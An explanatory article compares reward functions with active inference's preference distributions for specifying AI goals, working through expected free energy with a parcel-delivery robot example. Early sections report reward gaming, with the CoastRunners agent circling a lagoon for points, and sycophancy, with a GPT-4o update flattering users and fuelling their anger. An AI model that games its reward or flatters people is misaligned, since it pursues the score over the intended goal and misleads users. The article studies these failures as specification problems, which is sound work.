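# Specifying an AI agent's goals as preferred observations instead of rewards

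## Goals as rewards and goals as expected observations

Designers usually specify an AI agent's goal with rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as it acts and learns to maximize in total. In active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience, designers instead specify a probability distribution over what the agent should expect to observe, and the agent looks for actions that will make its observations fit that distribution. Some proponents of the theory say this avoids a well-known problem with rewards, which is that people often specify them incorrectly and get agents that pursue the wrong thing.

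A robot that carries parcels through an office building has a camera, wheel sensors and a clock. It can't directly observe the facts that matter most for its job, such as whether someone is about to step out of a doorway or whether the lift on the third floor works. Those facts are hidden states of the world. The camera image and the wheel counts are observations, which depend only loosely on the hidden states. For example, a wet floor and a polished floor can produce the same picture. The robot therefore has to infer which states probably caused its observations and act on that estimate. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, and people use it as the shared setting for comparing reward with active inference.

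### Rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is the field that builds agents around reward. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) compares the field with the newer theory named in its title. It takes its definition of reinforcement learning from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes it as learning which actions suit which situations so as to maximise a numerical signal. A reward function produces this signal by giving each situation or action a number, and the designers build the agent to maximise the long-run total. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. If they are right, designers can specify any goal by choosing the numbers.

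Choosing rewards is hard even in small cases. Sajid and colleagues ask whether an agent that runs a thermostat should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter. The question has no simple answer, because a week in May can also be cold. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function gives a high score to something its designers did not want.

The standard example of a reward that fails to capture the intended goal comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, timing its turns to knock them over as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into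 other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning had worked, since circling earned more points than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

OpenAI suggested at the time that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes might have prevented this. Developers of language models have since built human judgement into their reward signals on a large scale, but the rewards have still been misspecified. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, which are rated using reward signals, and is then updated to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. In April 2025 the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o. The resulting model flattered people,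 validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing its release. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic that spread through several generations of its models to a reward for playfulness in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without these words, the reward tended to score the versions with them higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

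OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers containing these mentions went back into later training data, making the model more likely to produce them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. The goblins did little harm, but a team with full access to its own reward function needed months to find out what behavior it was rewarding.

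### Organisms and surprise

Active inference starts from the question of how living things stay alive. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free energy principle in the 2000s as a mathematical account of this. An organism can survive in only a small share of the states its body and surroundings could be in. A fish, for example, cannot survive long out of water. So over the long run, an organism must avoid states that are improbable for its kind.

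The principle measures how improbable an outcome is by its surprise, a technical term from information theory that does not refer to a feeling. The surprise of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o), and its unit is the nat. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0 nats, an outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.69 nats, and an outcome with probability of about 0.37 has a surprise of 1 nat.

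Body temperature is the standard example. *Active inference goes to school* gives 37°C as the probable value for a human. If the distribution is a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree (an invented figure), a reading of 35°C is 8 nats more surprising than one of 37°C, and 39°C and 35°C are equally surprising. This fits how the body works, since it keeps its temperature within a range rather than maximising warmth. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, use the same example to point out that "surprise" in this literature covers what is unwanted as well as what is unexpected.

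The width of the curve is also part of the goal. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes bodily control using a distribution whose mean is the set point and whose variance is the tolerable range, which is tiny for blood oxygen and larger for blood pressure. *Consciousness in active inference* adds that the distribution can shift with circumstances. Heart rate and blood pressure may rise while an animal flees a predator, but core temperature can change much less.

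The biology explains why people who started with organisms described goals as distributions, but a reward can express this kind of goal too. A designer could write one that peaks at 37°C and falls on both sides.

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) reports that friends and colleagues who first hear of the principle of minimizing surprise invariably object that they should then close their eyes and stay in a dark room. Friston et al. partly agree, and call this a nice description of going to bed. But it cannot last, because dehydration or low blood sugar eventually sets in, and those are surprising states for a living human.

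An organism cannot calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to sum over every hidden cause that might have produced its sensations. It needs a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives the example of a heat source, where the temperature of the source is the hidden state and the warmth the agent senses is the observation. The model predicts observations from a given state, and the agent can also run it in reverse to get a probability for each state from an observation.

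The reverse step is usually approximate, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure the error. It measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p, by averaging ln(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. The order matters. A fair coin is 0.51 nats from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, while the biased coin is 0.37 nats from the fair one. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

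Free energy is then the surprise of an observation plus the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about hidden states from the exact answer:

F = KL[agent's beliefs ‖ exact beliefs given o] − ln p(o)

The first term cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and an agent that lowers F also limits its surprise. An equivalent form of F contains only the agent's beliefs and its generative model, so the agent can compute it without knowing the exact answer. The agent can lower F by revising its beliefs to fit what it observes, which is perception, or by acting so that what it observes fits the model. Active inference is the theory that derives both perception and action from F.

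### Putting the goal into the model

Engineers can give a machine the kind of expectations that evolution gives an organism. Friston and colleagues tried this on the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a car has to park at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak for the slope, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gather momentum. The usual solution learns a value for every combination of position and speed. Friston and colleagues instead specified a distribution of desired states, a bell curve centred on the parking place.

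The researchers first altered the forces in a simulated landscape so that everything in it ended up near the top of a hill. An agent with its actions switched off experienced this landscape for 16 trials and learned its dynamics. The researchers then returned the agent to the ordinary landscape, where nothing carries a car uphill, and switched its actions on. The agent's model still predicted that the car would arrive at the top. The agent acted to cancel the difference between that prediction and what it sensed, and the car reversed, gathered speed and climbed.

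According to the paper's abstract, none of this requires "the notion of reward, value or utility", which is a fair description of the agent's own calculations. But the researchers chose the bell curve and tuned a whole training environment to produce it, so all of the human specification was still present in the environment.

Later work specifies the goal more directly. Murray-Smith and colleagues list the parts that govern an active inference agent: a forward model of how the world changes under the agent's actions, an observation model of what its sensors would pick up, and a "preference prior". The preference prior is the preference distribution, p*, which gives high probability to the observations or states the designers want the agent to bring about. Much of the literature calls it "prior preferences".

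In this vocabulary, the agent has two kinds of expectation. One is a forecast, which may be unfavorable, of what would follow from each plan (a sequence of actions under consideration). The other is p*, which describes how things ought to turn out but is treated mathematically as another expectation. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, which rises, other things being equal, as the forecast departs from p*. Murray-Smith and colleagues quote a summary by Millidge and colleagues in which the agent reasons backward, assuming that its goals have been achieved and inferring which actions would most probably have led there.

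Sajid and colleagues treat any reward from the environment as just another observation, which the agent may or may not prefer. The value of an outcome therefore depends on the agent. Two agents in the same environment can prefer different outcomes, and one agent's preferences can change over time.

### The claim that this avoids misspecified rewards

Sajid and colleagues write that crafting a reward function is not easy, and that an agent may learn poor behaviour from a poorly specified one. They argue that active inference "bypasses this problem by replacing the traditional reward function" with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. They see a further advantage when designers have vague preferences or none, since the agent can learn preferences from experience. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) also describes specifying rewards for physical machines as notoriously difficult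 and an open problem. It argues that active inference has an advantage because including a preference model in the generative model "avoids a separate reward-design layer".

"Bypasses" can have a weak or a strong meaning. The weak meaning is that an active inference agent need not contain a reward function, so nobody can misspecify one. This is true by construction, but the agent can still behave badly. The strong meaning is that designers who fail to specify what they want as rewards will succeed, or at least fail less often, when they specify it as a distribution. Active inference would have helped with the boat or the goblins only if the strong claim is true.

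The 2019 paper gives some reason to hesitate over the strong meaning. It concedes that the contrast with reward is "in one sense" a false one, because one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse. But it argues that a difference remains, since an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution divides its time among outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. The paper's simulations, on a modified version of a small benchmark game called FrozenLake, compare how agents cope with a changing environment and with the absence of reward. The paper presents them as "purely an illustration of the conceptual premises", and they cannot show whether people make fewer mistakes when they write goals as distributions.

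The parcel robot makes it possible to check such arguments with numbers. Let every trip end in one of three observed outcomes, "delivered" (meaning on time), "late" or "collision", and let the designers choose this preference distribution:

| Outcome | Preferred probability p* | Surprise, −ln p* |
|---|---|---|
| delivered | 0.90 | 0.11 nats |
| late | 0.099 | 2.31 nats |
| collision | 0.001 | 6.91 nats |

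The designers chose these probabilities to specify what the robot should treat as normal. They did not measure how often it crashes, and the actual rate could be higher or lower than one trip in a thousand. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the designers cannot raise one without lowering another. They made a late parcel 99 times as probable as a collision, a difference of 4.6 nats of surprise. If they had assigned 0.01 to a collision and subtracted the increase from "late", the difference would have shrunk to 2.2 nats, and the probability distribution would have been equally valid.

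## How a preference distribution scores a plan

The preference distribution ranks outcomes, but the robot has to choose between plans, and any plan can end in any of the three outcomes. After each new observation, an active inference agent estimates the current state of the world, forecasts what each plan would lead to, scores each forecast against p*, turns the scores into probabilities and takes one action.

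### From a camera image to a forecast

Suppose the robot is about to enter a corridor and its camera shows a shiny patch of floor. In this invented example, the robot gives a wet floor a probability of 0.2 before looking. A wet floor looks shiny 90 percent of the time, and a dry one does so 30 percent of the time because the cleaners polish it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of seeing a shiny patch in that state, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for wet and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for dry. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the two, 0.42, gives a new probability of about 0.43 for a wet floor.

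In realistic models, the agent approximates this step by minimising the free energy F. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) compares this to finding the area of a coffee stain by assuming the stain is an ellipse.

The robot then uses its model to predict the outcome of each plan. The fast plan is to cross at full speed, which ends in a collision 4 percent of the time on a wet floor and 0.5 percent of the time on a dry one. The robot doesn't know which floor it is on, so it weights each rate by the probability of that floor, which gives 0.43 × 0.04 + 0.57 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02. Averaging the other outcomes the same way gives a forecast of 0.95 for "delivered", 0.03 for "late" and 0.02 for "collision". The cautious plan is to cross at walking pace, and its forecast for the same three outcomes is 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001.

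Some papers use P(o) for both the forecast and the preferences, which makes them easy to confuse. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues call them the forecast distribution and the target distribution, and place the target outside the generative model.

### Two forms of the score

The score of a plan π is its expected free energy, G(π), and the agent favours plans with a low one. In its first form the score is a sum of risk and ambiguity:

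G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p*(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The symbols refer to one future moment:

- s is the hidden state of the world at that moment, and o is the observation the agent will make.
- q(s|π) and q(o|π) are the agent's forecasts of the state and the observation if it follows plan π.
- p(o|s) is the observation model, meaning the probability of each observation given the state.
- p*(o) is the preference distribution.
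- H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.69 nats for a fair coin.
- E is an average over the states and observations in the forecast.

Risk, the KL term, grows as the forecast departs from the preferences. Ambiguity is high when the plan leads to states in which the sensors give unpredictable readings. For a plan with several steps, the agent sums G over the steps.

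The second form splits the same number differently. It is minus the information gain, minus the expected log preference:

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)]] − E[ln p*(o)]

The only new symbol is q(s|o,π), the belief the agent would hold about the state after following the plan and seeing o. Information gain is how far, on average, the observation would move the agent's beliefs. The expected log preference is high when p* assigns high probability to the forecast observations.

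To get from one form to the other, write the KL divergence and the entropy as averages of logarithms. Risk is E[ln q(o|π) − ln p*(o)] and ambiguity is −E[ln p(o|s)], so together they are

G(π) = E[ln q(o|π) − ln p(o|s)] − E[ln p*(o)]

Bayes' rule gives q(s|o,π) = p(o|s) q(s|π) / q(o|π). Rearranged, this means that q(o|π) / p(o|s) equals q(s|π) / q(s|o,π), and the second ratio can replace the first inside the logarithm:

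G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π)] − E[ln p*(o)]

The first average is now minus the information gain.

This derivation assumes that the plan affects observations only by changing the state, that the sensors will work in the future as the model describes them now, and that the agent updates its beliefs exactly. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that approximate updating leaves an extra KL term equal to the error of the approximation.

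The two forms agree in a small example. The robot thinks a floor is equally likely to be wet or dry, and it has no preference between a shiny picture and a matt one, so p* is 0.5 for each. The camera gives the right picture for the floor 90 percent of the time in a lit corridor and a random picture in a dark one.

| | Lit corridor | Dark corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.693 |
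| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
| Expected log preference | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.325 | 0.693 |

For the lit corridor, both forms give 0.325: risk plus ambiguity is 0 + 0.325, and the other form is −0.368 + 0.693. The robot takes the lit corridor even though its preference distribution gives both pictures the same probability. Seeking information is harmless here, but it can also lead an agent towards danger.

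To keep the computation manageable, an agent can use an approximation that treats all its hidden variables as independent of one another. Champion, Grześ and Bowman show that if the agent does this fully, expected free energy reduces to a preference for unambiguous states. The agent becomes what they call an "outcome-blind certainty seeker", and its preferred outcomes have no effect on its choices, however well its designers specified p*.

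### The fast plan against the cautious plan

For the two delivery plans, we assume that the final state is the outcome and that the robot observes it without error. Ambiguity is then zero, so expected free energy equals risk, the sum of q ln(q/p*) over the three outcomes.

| Outcome | p* | Fast plan, q | q ln(q/p*) | Cautious plan, q | q ln(q/p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0514 | 0.80 | −0.0942 |
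| late | 0.099 | 0.03 | −0.0358 | 0.199 | 0.1389 |
| collision | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0599 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Risk (nats)** | | | **0.0755** | | **0.0447** |

The cautious plan wins, with a risk of about 0.045 nats against 0.075. Single terms can be negative, but the total can't. The largest term for the fast plan comes from collisions, which it makes 20 times as probable as the target does. The cautious plan has exactly the target rate of collisions, so that outcome costs it nothing, and nearly all of its risk comes from being late twice as often as the designers specified. (By expected log preference alone, the fast plan would come out ahead.)

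The result depends on the camera image as well as on p*. If the image had shown a matt floor, the probability of a wet floor would have dropped to about 0.03, and the fast plan's predicted probability of a collision to about 0.006. If the probability taken from "collision" is added to "delivered", and a wet floor doesn't affect the outcome at walking pace, the fast plan's risk is about 0.042 nats. This is slightly below the cautious plan's 0.045, so the robot should go at full speed. A robot with a well-chosen p* can therefore still pick the wrong plan if its model of floors is bad.

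### From scores to an action

The agent converts scores to probabilities with a softmax, a function that raises e to the power of each negative score and divides by the total:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

The denominator sums over all the plans under consideration, each written π′. For the cautious delivery plan, exp(−0.0447) is 0.956, and for the fast one, exp(−0.0755) is 0.927, so their probabilities are 0.508 and 0.492 respectively.

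The two probabilities are nearly equal, so the robot's behavior depends on how it uses them. If it always takes the most probable plan, it is always cautious, but if it draws a plan at random according to the probabilities, it goes at full speed on almost half its trips. Designers can sharpen the softmax by first multiplying the scores by a constant. A constant of 100 would raise the cautious plan's probability to 96 percent. Designers have to choose this constant separately, because p* does not include it.

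*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) gives the complete rule, which also subtracts a free energy F for each plan inside the softmax. F measures how well a plan accounts for what the agent has observed so far, and it matters once a plan is under way. Here the robot has started neither plan, so F is the same for both and cancels.

Torresan and colleagues describe two ways to pick the next action. The agent can follow the most probable plan, or it can add up the probabilities of all the plans that start with each action and take the action with the highest total. Suppose one plan with a probability of 0.4 starts by turning left, and two others with probabilities of 0.3 each start by turning right. An agent following the most probable plan would turn left, but an agent using the totals would turn right, because the total is 0.6 for right and 0.4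 for left. They use the totals in their experiments.

The robot then takes that one action, looks at its next camera image and repeats the whole calculation. The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the plan. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ plans, or just over a million, so larger agents search only some of them.

### Terms for learning the model

So far the robot has been unsure about the state of the world but sure of its model. If it also has to learn the model, expected free energy gains two terms, which Torresan and colleagues call novelty. One is how much the robot expects to learn about its observation model, such as how often a wet floor looks shiny. The other is how much it expects to learn about how actions change the state, such as how far it skids when it brakes. Each is an expected KL divergence of the updated beliefs about the parameters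 from the current ones. The robot subtracts both from G, so plans score better when it expects to learn more from them.

Novelty and ambiguity can be high in different places. A dark corridor stays ambiguous however well the robot knows it, because the camera will never work there. A well-lit corridor that the robot has never entered may have little ambiguity but a lot of novelty.

### Where the formula comes from

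Expected free energy is supposed to follow from the free energy principle. The usual argument is that if an agent did not expect to choose plans that minimise future free energy, it would choose other plans, and so would not be an agent that minimises free energy. On this argument, the agent must expect to follow plans with low free energy, which it does by giving them a high prior probability.

Millidge and colleagues accept the shape of this argument but deny that it leads to G. They take the ordinary free energy, move it to a future moment and average it over the observations the agent forecasts. They call the result the free energy of the future. Written next to expected free energy, it differs in one place:

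Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p*(o,s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p*(o,s)]

Here p*(o,s) is a copy of the agent's model, biased so that preferred observations are probable. The free energy of the future uses the agent's beliefs after it sees the observation, while expected free energy uses its beliefs before. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy encourages exploration because its definition subtracts the information gain from the free energy of the future, and that minimising free energy into the future would by itself discourage exploration.

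Like ordinary free energy, their quantity is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the expected surprise of the agent's future observations under p*. The expected free energy, G, lacks this property. With exact updating, G equals that expected surprise minus the information gain, so an agent can lower G by learning more while its observations stay as far from the preferred ones as before.

If the parcel robot updates its beliefs exactly, the free energy of the future equals minus the expected log preference, which favours the fast plan. The choice between two formulas that look almost identical would then make the robot drive at full speed, even though the designers had written the same p* and supplied the same forecasts.

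Millidge and colleagues propose a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence of the agent's joint forecast of states and observations from the biased model. They find it easier to motivate because it directly measures the gap between what the agent predicts and what it wants. Unlike G, it also becomes ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived. Under the assumptions of the derivation above, it equals the risk term alone. The delivery plans would keep their scores of 0.075 and 0.045, but the lit and dark corridors would both score zero, so the robot would have no reason to choose the one where it can see. Millidge and colleagues say their results are not a direct argument against using expected free energy, and they dispute only that the free energy principle requires it.

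Champion, Bowman and colleagues found a different gap, in how the risk term is justified. Researchers write this term as a divergence either between observations, as above, or between states. The state version can be derived by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time, but the information-gain form does not follow from it. The observation version does yield that form, but according to Champion and colleagues nobody has yet rigorously justified it. Researchers can't simply convert one version into the other, because the state version is only an upper bound on the observation version.

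Even that bound holds only if some distribution over states would produce the preferred distribution over observations. If a sensor is right 60 percent of the time in each of two states, no mixture of the states can produce one of its readings 80 percent of the time. A designer who asks for 80 percent has specified a valid distribution over observations, but no distribution over states matches it.

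Friston and co-workers have defended the formula using physics, by studying the paths that a system can take through its possible states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to this work. It also argues from statistics that the formula combines Bayesian decision theory, where an agent chooses the action with the best expected result, with optimal experimental design, where a scientist chooses the experiment that should teach the most. In the information-gain form, one term comes from each field. This explains why somebody might want both terms, but not why they should carry equal weight.

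The derivation from physics also has a limit. Champion and colleagues explain that the different versions of the formula coincide when there are almost no random disturbances and the sensors lose almost no information. Such a system has hardly any ambiguity to penalise. Friston and co-workers acknowledge that the ambiguity term is then redundant, but they keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The parcel robot works on wet floors with a poor camera, so it falls outside the case where the derivation is cleanest.

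### Planning as ordinary inference

Several recent papers approach the problem from the other end. They keep ordinary free energy as the quantity to minimise and change the model until expected free energy comes out. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, start with a predictive model of states, observations, plans and unknown parameters, and multiply it by a preference distribution over states. They then multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

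- A factor for each plan, equal to e raised to the entropy of the states that the plan may lead to. It favours plans that keep many outcomes open.
- A factor for the states, which gets smaller as the observations from those states become less predictable. It produces the ambiguity term.
- A factor for pairs of states and observations, which gets larger with the amount they would teach the agent about its parameters. It produces novelty.

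The free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans, plus a constant and a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs differ from its predictive model. The best probabilities for the plans are again a softmax, but the quantity inside it is now −G minus the complexity and minus a penalty for plans that were initially improbable.

In the delivery example, the fast plan's outcomes have an entropy of 0.23 nats and the cautious plan's have 0.51 nats, so the factors for the plans are 1.26 and 1.66 respectively. With the forecasts held fixed, the cautious plan comes out ahead because its factor is larger.

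The new derivation brings perception and planning under one quantity. But Nuijten and colleagues write that they constructed the added factors so that expected free energy would appear, and did not choose them as intuitive prior beliefs. Millidge objected that the drive for information had been put into the formula by hand, and the new derivation still adds it by hand, though to the model instead. The factors are also odd as priors because they depend on the beliefs the agent will hold once it has finished planning, so the agent has to search for beliefs that agree with the factors those beliefs produce. The researchers report that standard optimisation converged in all their tests.

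In a test using a T-shaped maze, one arm held a reward, and a cue at a side location showed which arm. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the added factors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two planners without those factors never visited the cue and succeeded 48 and 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Older methods for minimising expected free energy also scored 100 percent, so in this maze the new derivation reproduced known behaviour.

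In a maze with random transitions, Nuijten and colleagues' method succeeded in every episode, while standard scoring of fixed plans succeeded in 61 percent. A fixed plan commits the agent to later actions before it knows where it will be. The first step of a good route can then look bad, because every fixed sequence that starts with it fails if a random transition sends the agent elsewhere. Their method gives an action for every state the agent might reach, so it can account for the agent reacting to where it ends up.

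A related problem affects any agent that reasons backwards from success, as active inference is often explained in the literature. The parcel robot could infer what it probably did, given that the parcel arrived on time. In most trips that ended well, nobody stepped out of a doorway, so the robot could end up planning as if nobody will. Researchers call this optimistic inference. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that the added factors don't fully fix it. Proper planning also needs a separate correction, from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, that penalises uncertainty about which action to take in each state. Without it, the agent can rely on lucky events that its actions cannot bring about.

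The same paper rewrites the three factors as entropy terms added to ordinary free energy, which *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already begun to do. Each term can then be removed separately to see what the agent stops doing. In RockSample, a small benchmark where an agent can inspect rocks from a distance before deciding whether to collect them, the full method collected 98.7 percent of the good rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01. All four methods without the novelty term went straight to the exit and earned 1.00, because collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average and, without novelty, the agents assigned no value to checking.

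*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) has since extended the added factors to models with three groups of unknown parameters, including those that govern how actions change the state. The mathematics of finding the best plan is less settled because some of the entropy terms push the agent's beliefs in opposite directions. The usual convergence guarantees therefore don't apply, and Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues had to tune by hand, for each environment, how quickly the beliefs may change.

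## When a preference distribution is a reward function

A designer who already has a reward for every outcome can turn it into a preference distribution. The tool is the same softmax that turns plan scores into probabilities:

p*(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Σ exp(βR(o′))

R(o) is the reward for outcome o, and the sum covers every possible outcome o′. The positive number β is the precision, which sets how sharply p* concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use this conversion to work out when active inference agents maximise reward. Taking logarithms reverses it:

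R(o) = (1/β) ln p*(o) + a constant

Because the constant is the same for every outcome, it can't change which plan has the highest expected reward, as long as all plans run for the same number of steps.

With β set to 1, and the constant chosen so that an on-time delivery earns 0, the parcel robot's preferences become this reward function:

| Outcome | p* | ln p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 |
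| late | 0.099 | −2.31 | −2.21 |
| collision | 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.80 |

The designers assigned a collision a probability 99 times lower than that of a late parcel, but its reward is only about three times as bad. An agent maximising these rewards would accept one collision to avoid four late parcels, which the designers may not have intended if they chose 0.001 with safety in mind.

Changing β amounts to raising each preferred probability to the power β and rescaling. If β is 2, the robot's preferences become 0.988 for "delivered", 0.012 for "late" and about one in 820,000 for "collision". As β approaches zero, all three outcomes become equally preferred.

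The conversion loses nothing, so every badly specified reward function has a matching badly specified preference distribution. OpenAI could have put the CoastRunners score through a softmax, and the resulting p* would have given the highest probability to the scores that the boat earned by circling in the lagoon. Preference distributions can help only if agents use them differently from rewards, or if people make fewer mistakes when writing them.

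### Matching and maximising

An agent that treats ln p* as a reward averages it over the forecast for each plan and picks the plan with the highest average. The average is −0.308 nats for the fast plan and −0.551 nats for the cautious one, so the agent picks the fast plan, even though it had the higher risk.

The two rankings differ because risk also depends on the entropy of the forecast:

risk = −E[ln p*(o)] − H[q(o|π)]

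The cautious plan scores 0.244 nats worse than the fast one before entropy is counted, but its forecast has 0.275 nats more entropy, which is enough to reverse the order. The entropy term favors plans with less predictable outcomes, whether or not they are safer, and would give the same credit if the uncertainty were between two kinds of collision. When the robot observes the outcome without error, this entropy is also its information gain, because each trip resolves all the uncertainty in the forecast.

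Precision sets the balance between the two terms because it multiplies the reward but not the entropy. Suppose the designers want fewer collisions and sharpen the robot's preferences by raising β from 1 to 1.2. The preferred probabilities become 0.934, 0.066 and 0.0003, so the preferred probability of a collision falls by almost three quarters. The fast plan's risk is now 0.079 nats and the cautious plan's is 0.097, so the robot switches to the fast plan, which collides 20 times as often. The switch happens at a β of about 1.13. It happens because sharpening also makes late parcels less acceptable, and the cautious plan produces a lot of them.

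The difference between matching and maximising disappears when each plan leads to a single outcome with certainty. The entropy is then zero, so risk equals cost, and an agent that always takes the best plan always produces its most preferred outcome, as a reward maximiser would. Sajid and colleagues describe active inference agents as dividing their time among outcomes in proportion to p*. When outcomes are certain, agents do this only if they draw plans at random from the softmax. If exactly one plan leads to each outcome, the plan that leads to o has probability exp(ln p*(o)) = p*(o). A parcel robot that chose plans this way, with a preference probability of 0.001 for collisions, would deliberately collide with something on one trip in a thousand, on average.

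### Infinite precision

Da Costa and colleagues prove what happens as β grows without limit. They begin with worlds where the agent observes the state directly, knows every transition probability and acts for a fixed number of steps. Each state has a reward. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every time, no other rule gives a higher expected total reward. This is the usual standard in reinforcement learning.

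In the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one whose future states have the most entropy, which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as keeping its options open.

The result concerns what the agent chooses as β grows, and designers can't get the same effect by using the limiting distribution itself as the target. That distribution would give "delivered" a probability of 1 and the other outcomes 0. The KL divergence is infinite whenever an outcome has some probability under the forecast but none under the target, so the fast and cautious plans would both have infinite risk, and the robot could not compare them.

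But even the best fixed plan can do worse than a rule that reacts to events, as it did in the maze with random transitions. Suppose the robot can reach an upper floor by a ramp, which gets it there on time on 70 percent of trips, or by going to a lobby with two lifts. One lift will be waiting, equally often the left or the right, and the robot has to take that one. The plans "lobby, then left lift" and "lobby, then right lift" each work half the time, so the ramp is the best fixed plan. But a robot that went to the lobby, saw which lift was waiting and took it would be on time on every trip.

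The standard active inference scheme takes the action whose plans have the highest total probability. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. In the lift example, the scheme chooses the ramp because it scores each lobby plan as if the robot would enter the chosen lift regardless of what it saw.

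Sophisticated inference, a recursive scheme that Friston and co-workers published in 2021, solves this problem. It starts at the last step and finds the best action for every state the agent might be in at that point. It then moves back one step and scores each action by its immediate risk plus the expected score of the best actions that could follow. The robot works out that it would enter whichever lift was waiting, so it gives the lobby its full value. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the limit this procedure is the same as backward induction, which Zermelo developed in 1913 to study chess, and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

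The results also hold when the agent observes only part of the world, provided it infers the hidden states exactly. Published versions of the recursive scheme generally approximate this inference, so the reward they earn depends on how good the approximation is.

Designers can use the theorems to build an active inference agent that does as well as a reward maximiser, but the theorems don't help if the reward is wrong. With the CoastRunners score as its reward and a high enough precision, a Bellman optimal agent would circle in the lagoon, probably more effectively than the original agent did.

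### Where the agent keeps the goal

Control as inference, a framework from reinforcement learning, also turns rewards into probabilities, but it puts them in a different part of the agent's model. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference.

In control as inference, the model includes a variable that records whether the agent succeeded at each step. The probability of success for a given state and action is e raised to the power of the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. Under the rewards in the table above, a delivery counts as a success with probability 1, a late parcel with probability 0.11 and a collision with probability 0.0011. The agent then assumes that it will succeed and infers its actions from that assumption.

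Active inference represents the goal as a prior over observations, while control as inference represents it as a likelihood, the probability of success given what happened. To isolate the effect of this choice, Millidge and colleagues constructed a variant of active inference that biases the probability of observations given states instead of the overall probability of observations. This variant loses the information gain term, and its objective in a partly observed world is identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed one. Bayes' rule relates the prior to the likelihood through a ratio of beliefs about the state before and after an observation, and the average logarithm of that ratio produces the information gain.

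The two kinds of agent therefore explore differently. Control as inference usually includes a bonus for varied actions, so its agents explore at random. Active inference agents seek observations they expect to learn from.

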